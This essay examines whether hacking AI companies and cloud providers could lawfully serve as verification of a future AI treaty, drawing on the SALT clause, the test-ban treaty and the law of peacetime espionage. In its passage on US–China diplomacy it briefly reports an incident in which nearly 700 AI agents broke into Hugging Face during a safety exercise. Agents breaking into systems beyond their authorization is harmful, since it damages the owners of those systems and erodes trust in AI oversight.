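# Hacking as treaty verification: whether cyber espionage could lawfully check compliance with AI agreements

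## What an AI treaty would have to check, and who could look

Verification is how the parties to a treaty judge whether the others are complying. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on national technical means (NTM), which are a state's own technical collection systems, such as satellites, that need no help from the side being observed. The SALT agreements of 1972, which set the first limits on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, let each side use NTM in a manner consistent with international law. Later treaties added cooperative measures, which require the inspected state to take part by declaring what it has, admitting inspectors, or accepting cameras and seals at agreed sites.

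Treaties on artificial intelligence, which so far exist mostly as proposals, would be hard to verify because a forbidden AI project can run in the same building and on the same chips as a permitted one. Missile treaties largely avoided this problem because silos are large and easy to see. The most direct way to learn what a computer is doing is to get into it, and intelligence services have long experience of hacking each other's computers. A state might therefore be tempted to check a rival's compliance by hacking its AI companies and the cloud providers that rent them computing power.

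Cyber intrusion means entering a computer network without its owner's permission. An intruder who only copies or observes information is engaged in collection, while one who alters, disables or destroys systems or data is engaged in sabotage. An owner who finds an intruder with administrator privileges cannot easily tell which of the two is intended. Collection alone can also do serious harm. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are stored as files, so an intruder who copies them has the model, which may be the owner's most valuable asset.

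### What the agreements would limit

No treaty that both limits AI development and provides for verification is publicly known, so what one would check has to be inferred from proposals. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expected two main kinds of violation. The first is an unauthorized training run. Training produces a model's weights, and a common measure of its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP. A treaty could cap that number or require a licence for runs above it, and it could also restrict the kinds of data or the training algorithms that developers use. The second is an unauthorized data center, which exceeds agreed limits on computing capacity or which a state never declared.

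Some possible limits have little to do with the size of a training run. Wasil and colleagues mention agreements to keep AI out of nuclear systems, military research, or AI research that could set off uncontrolled AI development. The last of these would be the hardest to police, because the banned research might need only a small team, some code and a modest share of a cluster that is also used for other work, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips.

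In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how one government could locate another's AI chips, how it could confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and how it could be sure that a safety test was run on the real model and not on a tamer substitute. Progress on the first question helps surprisingly little with the other two. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that has since drafted its own AI treaty.

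### What shows from outside

Buildings, electricity use and hardware all leave traces that a foreign government can detect without permission. Wasil and colleagues list five methods as national technical means and suggest how a cheating state might evade each one.

| Method | What it picks up | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Cooling units, heat, movement of equipment | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
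| Whistleblowers | Inside knowledge of undeclared sites or projects | Impose secrecy and keep the organisation small |
| Energy monitoring | Power consumption, and so a rough count of operations | Mask the consumption, or put the data center in a power plant |
| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips and other equipment | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |

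With a decent estimate of a data center's power supply, an outside analyst can tell whether a violation was possible, but not whether one occurred. The number of operations a site could have performed is roughly the energy it consumed multiplied by the number of operations its chips perform per unit of energy. A data center that draws 10 megawatts for 30 days uses about 2.6 × 10^13 joules. If its chips perform 4 × 10^11 operations per joule (a round number, assumed for illustration), it could have performed about 10^25 operations that month, as many as the largest training runs of 2024. But the power reading would be the same if the site had used that energy to answer customers' questions all month. Wasil and colleagues also warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

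Customs data have a similar weakness, and recent events have made it worse. A surge of imported AI chips far beyond what a country's declared data centers need would be good grounds for suspicion, but customs data are poor evidence about a country that makes its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was building up its own chip industry, although he thought that industry was many years behind. The same report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describes new US restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Washington had an export-control reason for these restrictions, but overseas rental also matters for verification, because Chinese entities can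 use it to train models on chips that never appear in Chinese customs records.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips is a better way to verify compliance than hunting for secret data centers. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model together. If a treaty banned large runs, they argue, a cheater would probably spread the work around, so even a site with about 5,000 chips might need watching. But their proposed ways of tracking chips rely on inspectors who count them and install cameras, or on new chips that report their own location. These are cooperative measures rather than national technical means.

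### What does not show

A verifier that knows where every chip is still has to find out what the chips are doing, which Scher and Thiergart describe as the difficult part. Among the methods they discuss, a data center could keep a register of all its work, and a verifier could re-run a sample of the listed jobs to check that the register is accurate. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a forbidden training run. The sampling requires a computing facility that both governments trust not to leak the other's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Another method limits the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of, say, 128 could exchange data quickly with each other, but the group's connection to the outside would be fast enough only to send answers to users, not the much larger volume of updates that distributed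 training requires. This method needs modest changes to existing technology and someone with physical access to confirm that the changes are still in place.

Scher and Thiergart think verification of many AI agreements is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments want it badly enough and the monitored countries take some part. They say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first, though. Wasil and colleagues consider national technical means a good starting point, but weak against software-level violations and determined concealment.

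That leaves the case in which a government suspects a violation, but the methods that could settle the matter need the suspect's cooperation, and the suspect refuses or only pretends to cooperate. Hacking looks attractive in this case. A large computing cluster runs a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips, and its records typically show how many chips each job used and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours and by the chips' speed gives an estimate of the quantity that a FLOP threshold limits. An intruder might also find the training code, the test results and engineers' messages about what they are building. Satellites can't supply this information. An inspector might, but Wasil and colleagues note that the host could doctor its logs before an inspection. An unexpected intruder may reach the records before the host alters them.

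Even so, their list of national technical means omits network intrusion. It belongs there by their own test, which is whether a state can use a method without the suspected country's approval. (This test is looser than the Cold War usage, since it admits whistleblowers and bank reports, which are hardly technical collection systems in the sense that satellites are.) The closest entry is energy monitoring, which they write could draw on "grid data obtained via espionage". They do not say how the spies would get the data, but it could easily be by hacking, since grid data sit on computers.

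The omission is not evidence of a considered rejection, since Wasil and colleagues compiled their methods from earlier literature and informal interviews and describe the result as an initial step, not a systematic survey. Their paper does suggest some reasons for caution, however. They worry that even agreed on-site inspections could strike a government as invasive and raise concerns about its sovereignty. A government would probably see uninvited inspection through its networks as at least as invasive. Scher and Thiergart list protecting model weights against theft among the jobs that must start early, and one of their more promising ideas is to lock a model inside a data center with strong security and monitor that data center closely. This conflicts with verification by hacking, because it requires networks that foreign services cannot penetrate.

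### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are talking about AI, but not yet about limits that anyone could verify. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (American documents use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

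The first AI incident experts mention is a break-in by an agent acting on its own, which is awkward for anybody who hopes to verify a treaty by hacking, because a verifier's break-in might look much the same to the victim. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments would probably notify each other when such an agent broke into websites or other online systems on either side. He was thinking of recent cases like the one in July, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Beijing or Washington would assure the other after such an event that no deliberate attack was under way. A government using hacking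 to verify a treaty would find that assurance even harder to give, because its break-in would be deliberate.

The United States and China kept discussing AI in November but put little in writing. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observed that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be or when they would be negotiated. Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had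 agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

The difference between those two versions would matter to a verifier, but no agreed text resolves it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The formal dialogue was a separate event, dated to the 27th of the month in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. A preview by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests an agenda that covered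 a shared grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and including more countries in the discussion, but not limits on computing power.

Few observers expect this to lead to arms control soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, also expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. They note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, where the state has far more authority over its companies, several agencies share oversight and no central body specialises in AI safety. Governments can hardly declare to a foreign power information they have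 not received from their own companies. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for an international AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester next year, though Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that few people know what form it would take.

Any treaty text is therefore still to be written, and its drafters could address hacking or leave it out. Sabotage is not relevant here, because wrecking a data center might enforce a treaty but would not show whether the other side was complying. The legal question is whether breaking into the networks of the other party's AI companies and cloud providers could qualify as national technical means, if an AI treaty let each party verify compliance by such means, used consistently with international law. Whatever the legal answer, the strategic question is whether the rivalry between the two governments would become steadier or more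 dangerous if each knew the other was doing this and openly chose not to contest it, without conceding any right to do it.

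## What SALT's reference to international law let in and kept out

An AI treaty that copied its verification clause from SALT (the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) would use words that the United States and the Soviet Union put into two agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited each side's defences against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, with some allowance for replacing old ones. The clause is Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the agreement, and its three paragraphs are the same in both, except that one refers to "this Treaty" and the other to "this Interim Agreement".

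### The clause, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 commits each party to use the national technical means at its disposal to check compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Neither agreement defines national technical means or lists the principles. The wording does not rule out a lawful network intrusion.

The paragraph also ties these means to the purpose of assuring each side that the other is complying. This probably constrained almost no one in 1972, since a satellite photographs whatever lies beneath it, but it would constrain a hacker more. An intruder who reads a computing cluster's job records to see whether a company has exceeded a limit on training is checking compliance. If the same intruder also copies the model weights, the copying is hard to defend as verification, because a verifier can normally check a limit on training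 runs without them.

When the State Department (1972) sent both agreements to President Nixon, it explained that paragraph 1 required no change in current operating practices for the systems that would serve as national technical means. Washington evidently already regarded those systems as lawful. But this assurance covers only the systems that the United States meant to use for verification, which the State Department did not list, not everything American intelligence was doing at the time.

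In paragraph 2, the non-interference clause, each party promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". The clause therefore protects those means only when they are used lawfully and for verification. The State Department gave the example of a satellite in orbit, which neither side could now obstruct. But if the Soviet Union had found an American device operating unlawfully on its territory, it could have removed the device without breaching this paragraph.

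Whether the Americans would then have breached the agreement themselves is less clear. On one view they would have, because paragraph 1 obliges them to verify by lawful methods. On another, paragraph 1 governs only the methods a state puts forward as verification, so ordinary espionage falls outside the agreement. On either view, the clause does not protect unlawful collection.

The agreements provided no judge to decide which collectors were lawful. The two governments set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where either could complain about interference, but only after the interfering state had acted on its own judgment of the law. Robert Perry, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much work for the US military, pointed out in *The Faces of Verification* (1977) that the Soviet Union could redefine on its own which means were permissible. It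 could then interfere with the rest and claim that the clause had never covered them.

Paragraph 3 bans deliberate concealment measures that impede verification by national technical means, but it does not repeat the condition that those means be used lawfully. Read literally, it would forbid the Soviet Union to hide a missile even from a spy plane that had no right to be overhead. This reading is probably wrong, since the agreements provide only for lawful verification. The same omission would matter in an AI treaty, however, because much of network security is a form of concealment. A company that encrypts its files and restricts access to them hides them from verifiers as well as thieves.

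SALT's negotiators dealt with a similar problem by exempting "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices" from the ban. A comparable exemption for existing security practices would presumably let companies keep their encryption. The SALT exemption caused disputes, however. Six days before the signing, the US delegation announced that it attached particular importance to Article V for the fitting out and berthing of submarines, because it was worried about work done under covers. Perry reports that Americans later accused the Soviets of taking unfair advantage of the exemption.

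Statements like the one on submarines have a weakness, because one side makes them alone. When a senator suggested in 1975 that Soviet changes to long-range missiles were a clear violation of the understandings between the two countries, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger replied that the Soviets might have violated "our interpretation of our unilateral statement", but that he was not sure what binding force this had on them.

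### What the negotiators left undefined

Both governments had reasons to leave national technical means undefined, and they had come to rely on the term because they could not agree about inspectors. According to Perry, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection from 1946 to 1970, while the Soviet Union usually answered that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, suggested publicly that the United States could rely on its "own unilateral capability", and after July 1968 the government was privately ready to do so. It still officially asked for inspections until 1970, when the Soviet Union rejected them outright.

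*Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history on the educational site atomicarchive.com, also notes that the clause grew out of a search for methods that would not require entering the other side's territory. A verifier who enters the other side's networks would be taking, without permission, some of the access that the Soviet Union had refused.

The American reason for vague wording was secrecy. In 1969 the US government regarded satellites as the only feasible way to monitor a strategic arms agreement, but it did not publicly admit to having them. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran them, set out the problem in *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, its talking notes for an interagency meeting. In September 1968 the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drafted a paper that would let American delegates say "information-gathering satellites"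 when they discussed national means of verification. The delegates were also to establish the idea that neither side should interfere with such means. Within days, however, an interagency committee took the position that the agreement itself would not mention observation satellites.

By May 1969 the delegation had permission to tell the Soviets that national means included satellites, but not how good the satellites were. In talks with NATO allies, the United States was to define the term as referring "primarily" to satellites, which left room for other means. The NRO did not want the Senate's review of the agreements to lead to disclosure that satellite reconnaissance existed. It also preferred not to discuss a NASA idea for an unclassified satellite that would verify the agreement in the interest of the whole world.

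Secrecy on this scale left even insiders unsure what the term meant. After the 1970 round of talks in Vienna, Gordon Bass, an Air Force major at the NRO, asked for a briefing from officers on the negotiating staff. One item on his list was the definition of "national means of verification" (Bass 1970, *Debriefing on Vienna SALT Talks*).

The Soviets were no more explicit. Perry writes that in 1970 they made it plain that they would distinguish permissible national means from espionage, but neither side wrote the distinction into the treaty. The Soviets' only example, given informally, was the U-2, the American spy plane that had flown over their territory until they shot one down in 1960. The US delegation did not press them on what else they might have in mind. This was probably prudent, since a precise answer could have excluded something the Americans were using.

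Perry credits the Soviets with the word "technical" but does not say which side proposed the reference to international law. The NRO's summary of the 1968 paper includes the idea of non-interference without any legal condition. That might suggest the condition came later, perhaps from Moscow, but a few lines in a set of talking notes are thin evidence. It is clearer why each government could agree to the condition. It gave the Soviets a ground for excluding the U-2 and anything like it, and it gave the Americans protection for satellites, provided the Soviets accepted satellites as lawful.

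The U-2 example is also ambiguous. According to Perry, nobody established whether the Soviets objected to the flight through their airspace or to the detail the aircraft's cameras could record. He thought it conceivable that they tolerated satellites partly because they believed satellite pictures were worse. If so, better satellites might one day have counted as espionage, even in the same orbits.

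Hacking is hard to justify under either interpretation of the Soviet complaint. If the complaint was about detail, an intruder who reads engineers' messages learns far more than a camera could show at any height. If it was about entering sovereign territory, hacking's status depends on whether a remote intrusion counts as entering, which a state accused of hacking would deny. A government that wanted hacking to qualify would have to show that the Soviet objection was narrower than both, for instance that it concerned only the physical presence of an aircraft.

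### How Soviet objections to satellites faded

In 1960 the Soviet jurist G. Zhukov wrote in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* that efforts to use satellites to collect intelligence were unlawful. If this had remained the Soviet position, the SALT clause's reference to international law would have excluded satellite reconnaissance, the method the clause was meant to protect.

Perry reports that in July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that satellites could replace on-site inspections in verifying a ban on nuclear tests. This was apparently the first informal comment by either side on the subject. Less than nine years later, in April 1972, both delegations were treating satellites and other national means as a normal part of the bargain. Perry also reports that on 5 May the Soviet delegation remarked that national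 means were good enough to identify the other side's current missile-defence test ranges, which implied that the Soviet Union had been watching American test sites.

The Soviet Union probably changed its position for two reasons. It had begun to fly reconnaissance satellites of its own, which a rule against them would have restricted. It could also offer satellites as an alternative whenever Washington demanded inspectors, whom it wanted much less. John Newhouse, a historian of the talks whom Perry quotes, pointed out that the Soviet Union was a closed society competing with an open one and had little to gain from inspections in the United States.

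The history of satellite reconnaissance gives some reason to think that hacking could become an accepted means of verification. Satellites became accepted without needing a treaty, mostly through a dozen years of practice and a convenient bargain. The United States and China both have capable hackers, and both might prefer quiet intrusion to resident inspectors. But a satellite stays outside the territory it observes, cannot alter anything there, and serves both sides more or less equally. An intruder in a data center does not reliably meet any of these conditions.

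### Testing other Cold War methods

When Perry wrote in 1977, neither government had officially explained what "national technical means" referred to, and he found the unofficial accounts contradictory. Working out how far the clause reached therefore means applying its words, and the general rules on territory, sea and diplomacy, to each monitoring method.

| Method | Where the collector was | Was it lawful? | Did the clause protect it? |
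|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance satellite | In orbit, above national airspace | Yes, as both sides accepted by 1972 | Yes |
| U-2 flight over the Soviet Union | In Soviet airspace | No | No |
| Listening post in a neighbouring country | On the host's territory, with its consent | Probably | Probably |
| Ship offshore | On the high seas | Yes | Probably |
| Tap on a cable in territorial waters | On the coastal state's seabed | No | No |
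| Embassy antenna | In the host's capital, on protected premises | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Interception of leaders' car telephones | Wherever the receiver was | Depends on the receiver's location | Doubtful |
| Human agent | On the target's territory | Against local law; disputed in international law | No |

Location decides most of these cases. A U-2 that flew along the Soviet border would have been lawful, even with the same cameras as one that crossed it. The listening post is similar because it picks up signals that have already left Soviet territory. There is also some direct evidence that verification equipment could stand on foreign soil. The State Department noted that the ABM Treaty barred new early-warning radars in third countries but set no such limit on radars for national means of verification. In a joint statement attached to the treaty, both delegations also exempted verification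 radars from a general ceiling on the power of large radars, so they did not have only satellites in mind as technical means.

A host country had made no promise to either superpower under the SALT agreements, however, so the clause could not stop it from expelling a listening post at any time.

Spying from ships raised a legal problem that hacking would raise again. Ships may listen from the high seas, but in another state's territorial waters they have only a right of innocent passage, which does not cover spying. In 1972 the Soviet Union claimed territorial waters twelve nautical miles wide, while the United States recognised only three. An American ship could therefore listen from eight miles offshore lawfully in the American view but not in the Soviet one. The SALT clause could not resolve this dispute, because it referred the parties to international law, and they disagreed about what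 that law was.

Embassies are harder to classify. Diplomatic law allows an embassy to find out about conditions in the host country, but only by lawful means, and requires diplomats to respect local law. A rooftop antenna that intercepts government communications probably breaks both rules, although the host may not enter the building to remove it. Soviet leaders' car telephone calls travelled by radio, so the receiver could have been inside an embassy or far beyond the border, and its legality would have depended on its location. Even a lawful receiver might not have served the purpose set out in paragraph 1. The calls might have revealed whether a missile breached the agreement, but listening for news of the leaders' health or rivalries was not verification.

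The word "technical" excludes human agents, whether or not recruiting them is lawful, and would also exclude the whistleblowers on Wasil and colleagues' list. Some hacks are harder to classify. An intrusion that relies on an employee's stolen password is technical, but an operation in which a bribed employee plugs in a device is partly human.

Of these methods, the cable tap is closest to a network intrusion used for collection. Equipment attached to another state's communications copies what passes through and leaves the traffic otherwise undisturbed. SALT's wording did not protect a tap in Soviet waters. A state that favoured hacking would instead compare hacking with the listening post, because the hacker sits at a desk at home. But the hacker's software runs on a machine in the other country. SALT's negotiators never had to say which location counts, since a camera or a receiver in 1972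 was in one place at a time.

### The test-ban treaty adds sovereignty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and is still not in force, kept the SALT formula but changed it in ways that would all make hacking harder to justify. The text appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The international verification system in Article IV consists of monitoring stations, consultations, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures, and does not include national technical means. Instead, paragraph 5 provides that no party "shall be precluded from using information" from national technical means, in a manner consistent with the same generally recognized principles of international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States".

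The test-ban wording adds sovereignty by name, and that is the principle a victim of hacking is most likely to invoke. It does not settle whether copying data from a foreign server violates sovereignty. But under the SALT wording, the server owner's government would have to argue both that sovereignty is among the relevant principles and that the hacker violated it. Under the test-ban wording, it would only have to argue the violation.

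Paragraph 5 is also more modest than the SALT provision it descends from. In 1972 the parties undertook to use their technical means, whereas in 1996 they agreed only that no party would be barred from using the resulting information. The phrase about international law is slightly ambiguous, because it could describe how a state uses the information or how its technical means obtained it. The next paragraph favours the second reading, since it protects national technical means "operating in accordance with paragraph 5". If that is right, a state could not make an unlawful intrusion lawful by handling the stolen data carefully.

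The protection is also narrower than it was under SALT. Parties may not interfere with lawful national technical means, but they keep the right to protect sensitive sites and activities unrelated to the treaty. Paragraph 7 adds a right to prevent the disclosure of unrelated confidential data. The general provisions contain no counterpart to SALT's ban on deliberate concealment. Copied into an AI treaty, these rules would favour those defending networks. Most of what a cloud provider stores belongs to customers who have never trained a large model, so whenever the provider's government shut out a foreign intelligence service, it could say it was protecting unrelated data.

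### What China and Iran declared

China and Iran signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, and both attached declarations about spying (Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). China endorsed verification measures consistent with the treaty but firmly opposed any state's abuse of verification rights, "including the use of espionage or human intelligence", to encroach on China's sovereignty and harm its legitimate security interests "in violation of universally recognized principles of international law".

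China's sentence can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, the closing words limit the objection, so China opposes espionage only when it infringes Chinese sovereignty and breaks international law. On the broader reading, espionage is an example of abuse, and the closing words describe what is wrong with all abuse of verification rights. The grammar slightly favours the broader reading, because "including" introduces espionage as a kind of abuse without exempting any espionage.

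The difference has practical effect only if some espionage against China respects its sovereignty. A government that considers every covert operation on its territory a violation would object to the same acts under either reading, and nothing in the declaration suggests that Beijing had a lawful kind of espionage in mind. More significantly, China limited its declaration to the abuse of verification rights. The declaration does not cover spying that a state conducts as ordinary intelligence work and never presents as verification, even if it targets the same computers. Nor does it mention national technical means by name.

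Iran was blunter. It interpreted the treaty as giving national technical means only a "complementary" role, wanted states to phase them out as the international monitoring system developed, and declared that they "should not be interpreted to include information received from espionage and human intelligence". Under that interpretation, espionage would not be a lawful means of verification. Like China, Iran distinguished espionage from human intelligence, so neither declaration is limited to human spies. A remote intrusion that copies files fits the ordinary meaning of espionage reasonably well.

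Iran said that its reading rested on the deliberations of the committee that negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Iran had an interest in making this claim, and the final text only partly supports it. If the committee had agreed to exclude espionage explicitly, it could have written that into the treaty. Instead, it settled on respect for sovereignty and a duty in paragraph 2 not to abuse the right of verification. The most likely explanation is a compromise in which governments that feared espionage won a general principle and governments with good satellites avoided a list of forbidden methods.

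China's conduct in Geneva fits this explanation, although its best-documented quarrel was about inspections. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, says that China held firm late in the talks on two issues, one of them the possible abuse of on-site inspections. The worry about inspections was connected to the worry about technical means, because a party may rely on information from its own technical means when it asks for an inspection. A state with superior intelligence could therefore use what it had gathered secretly to demand entry. The treaty gives all parties an equal right to verify, whatever their technical and financial capabilities, but it could not remove the differences in their satellite capabilities. The Stanford report adds that China was not entirely satisfied with the final draft but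 accepted it as the best available result.

Neither declaration has much legal force. Although the Dutch database files them under "reservation", Article XV forbids reservations to the treaty's articles, so they can at most record how the two governments understood the text. Neither government has ratified the treaty. The database shows no formal objection to the passage on espionage in either declaration. Israel did protest against Iran's declaration, but over Israel's own place in a regional group. Silence about a treaty that is not in force is weak evidence that other states agreed. The American statement on submarines in 1972 had the same defect.

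The declaration is stronger evidence of what China would say about an AI treaty. Beijing has told other states in writing that it considers espionage an abuse of verification rights when it infringes Chinese sovereignty. An American negotiator who proposed the SALT wording for AI, and later claimed that it covered intrusions into Chinese data centers, would be making a claim that China had publicly contested thirty years earlier. The negotiator's best reply would be that China objected only to unlawful espionage, and that copying data from a foreign network breaks no rule of international law.

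## Whether international law permits spying

Lawyers have disagreed for over a century about how international law treats peacetime espionage, and whether copying data from a foreign network breaks international law depends on the answer. Almost every country punishes foreign spies under its own criminal law, but a state can criminalize acts that international law does not prohibit. International law comes mainly from treaties and custom, and no treaty bans espionage in general. A customary rule requires widespread state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or allows the practice.

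The modern argument began after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 in 1960. The international lawyers Quincy Wright and Julius Stone took opposite sides in a 1962 volume of essays on the affair, and most later writers have started from one of their positions or tried to avoid choosing between them.

### Permitted because nothing forbids it

In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice decided the *Lotus* case between France and Turkey. Lawyers commonly draw from it the principle that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit. On that principle, espionage is lawful if no treaty or custom prohibits it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 1991 judgment quoted in *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020). The court found no agreement on spying and no custom that permitted, prohibited or regulated it, and held that peacetime espionage was not unlawful.

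Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, took a similar view in a 2020 speech excerpted in *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a web page from NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). He said international law did not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involved "some degree of physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory", because there was no anti-espionage treaty and many states practised it.

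Richard Falk, another contributor to the 1962 volume, explained that under this principle, a state objecting to spying has to show that the spy's government broke an existing rule. But the principle gives the spy little protection, because the target is free to act too. On this logic, Falk wrote, the United States could launch its observation satellites and the Soviet Union could shoot them down, if it claimed to be acting in self-defence.

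The premise that nothing forbids espionage is weak, because a rule can forbid an act of spying without mentioning spying. If states may not send officials into each other's territory without consent, an agent who crosses the border to photograph a missile breaks that rule, whatever the purpose of the trip. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden*, international lawyers now concede this point. Those who defend spying as lawful argue instead that custom has created an exception for it.

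Espionage is an odd candidate for customary law, since states do it secretly, deny it when caught, and imprison foreigners who do it to them. The Leiden post explains that custom develops when one state makes a claim and others accept or reject it, which they can't do if the conduct is hidden from them. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, have both excluded secret conduct from the practice that creates custom. A leak doesn't make the conduct count unless the state admits the conduct was its own.

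Open conduct must also meet a high bar to change international law. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice treated departures from a rule as breaches, unless the state claimed an exception that other states shared in principle. Some governments admitted to spying after Edward Snowden leaked documents about US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programmes in 2013, but the Leiden post finds these admissions too scattered to support a rule. Wright had already argued that a common practice does not become law if those who engage in it feel it is wrong.

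Lubin replies that secrecy is a matter of degree. He calls espionage a shallow secret, because everyone knows it goes on even if the details stay hidden. To explain the denials and punishments, he borrows a distinction from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A claim-right imposes a duty on someone else. A liberty is only the absence of a duty not to act, so others may still get in the way. For example, each runner in a race has a liberty to win, but the others have no duty to let him win.

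If spying is a liberty, a government can spy abroad and jail the spies it catches at home without contradicting itself. In the row over American monitoring of Angela Merkel, Germany told the top US intelligence official in Berlin to leave. In 2015, the press revealed that Germany's foreign intelligence service had been spying on European ministries. Lubin sees two governments each using a liberty and resisting the other's use of it, though many people saw hypocrisy.

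This explains why governments can punish spying while doing it themselves, but not whether they believe the law gives them a liberty to spy. Lubin concedes that governments lack the vocabulary to explain their position in public, and although he can supply it, he can't make the claim for them. His best example is from 2018, when Israel displayed documents that its agents had stolen from Iran's secret nuclear archive. He writes that not even Iran challenged the legality of the operation, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency welcomed the chance to review the papers. Iran's silence is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Iran dismissed the display as a "prearranged show", and complaining about the theft would have conceded that the documents were genuine.

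The secrecy objection therefore seriously weakens the case for a customary exception. It weakens the *Lotus* argument much less, because that argument does not depend on a custom of spying as long as no general rule forbids the intrusion.

### Unlawful because it breaches territorial sovereignty

Wright thought that a general rule forbade spying. States must respect one another's territorial integrity and political independence, and he argued that a state violates this duty when it sends agents into another's territory without consent, even if only to collect information. He called espionage a form of "illegal intervention". A Dutch court had reached a similar conclusion in 1949, when it held that spying ordered by a state is an international wrong for which that state is responsible.

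Terry (2020) considers peacetime espionage "usually clearly unlawful", whether by traditional or cyber methods. Russell Buchan, whom Lubin quotes, applies the territorial argument to computers. He argues that a state is sovereign over the cyber infrastructure on its territory, so a foreign service that penetrates it violates that sovereignty even if it does no damage. On this view, an American service that copied job records from a Chinese cloud provider would act unlawfully even if its staff never left the United States.

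*The Sound of Silence* (Sander 2019) reports that after the Snowden leaks, Brazil's president called the NSA's surveillance a breach of international law, Mexico and Indonesia made similar complaints, and China said that it had "flagrantly breached international laws". But these protests were few, given how many countries the surveillance had reached, and Sander doubts that all of them were sincere, since Brazil also admitted to spying. Brazil's admission concerned spying inside its own borders, though, which does not violate another country's territory. The United States said little when its own government was the victim. After intruders took personnel records covering 22.1 million people from a federal agency, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, remarked that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

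Lubin argues that a rule governments break this routinely is scarcely a rule. He cites the jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that law must have some minimum effect to be valid. A good example is the treaty rule that makes embassy premises inviolable. When Congress debated a surveillance law in 1978, the administration produced a list of states that spied on American missions abroad, as evidence that such a common practice did not violate the treaty on diplomatic relations.

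If frequent spying made spying lawful, governments could repeal any rule by breaking it often enough. Their habit of denying that they spy also suggests they think it breaks a rule. Lubin's argument about fairness is stronger. A law that depends on territory lets rich states spy from a distance but prohibits the cheaper methods of poor states, which have to send people.

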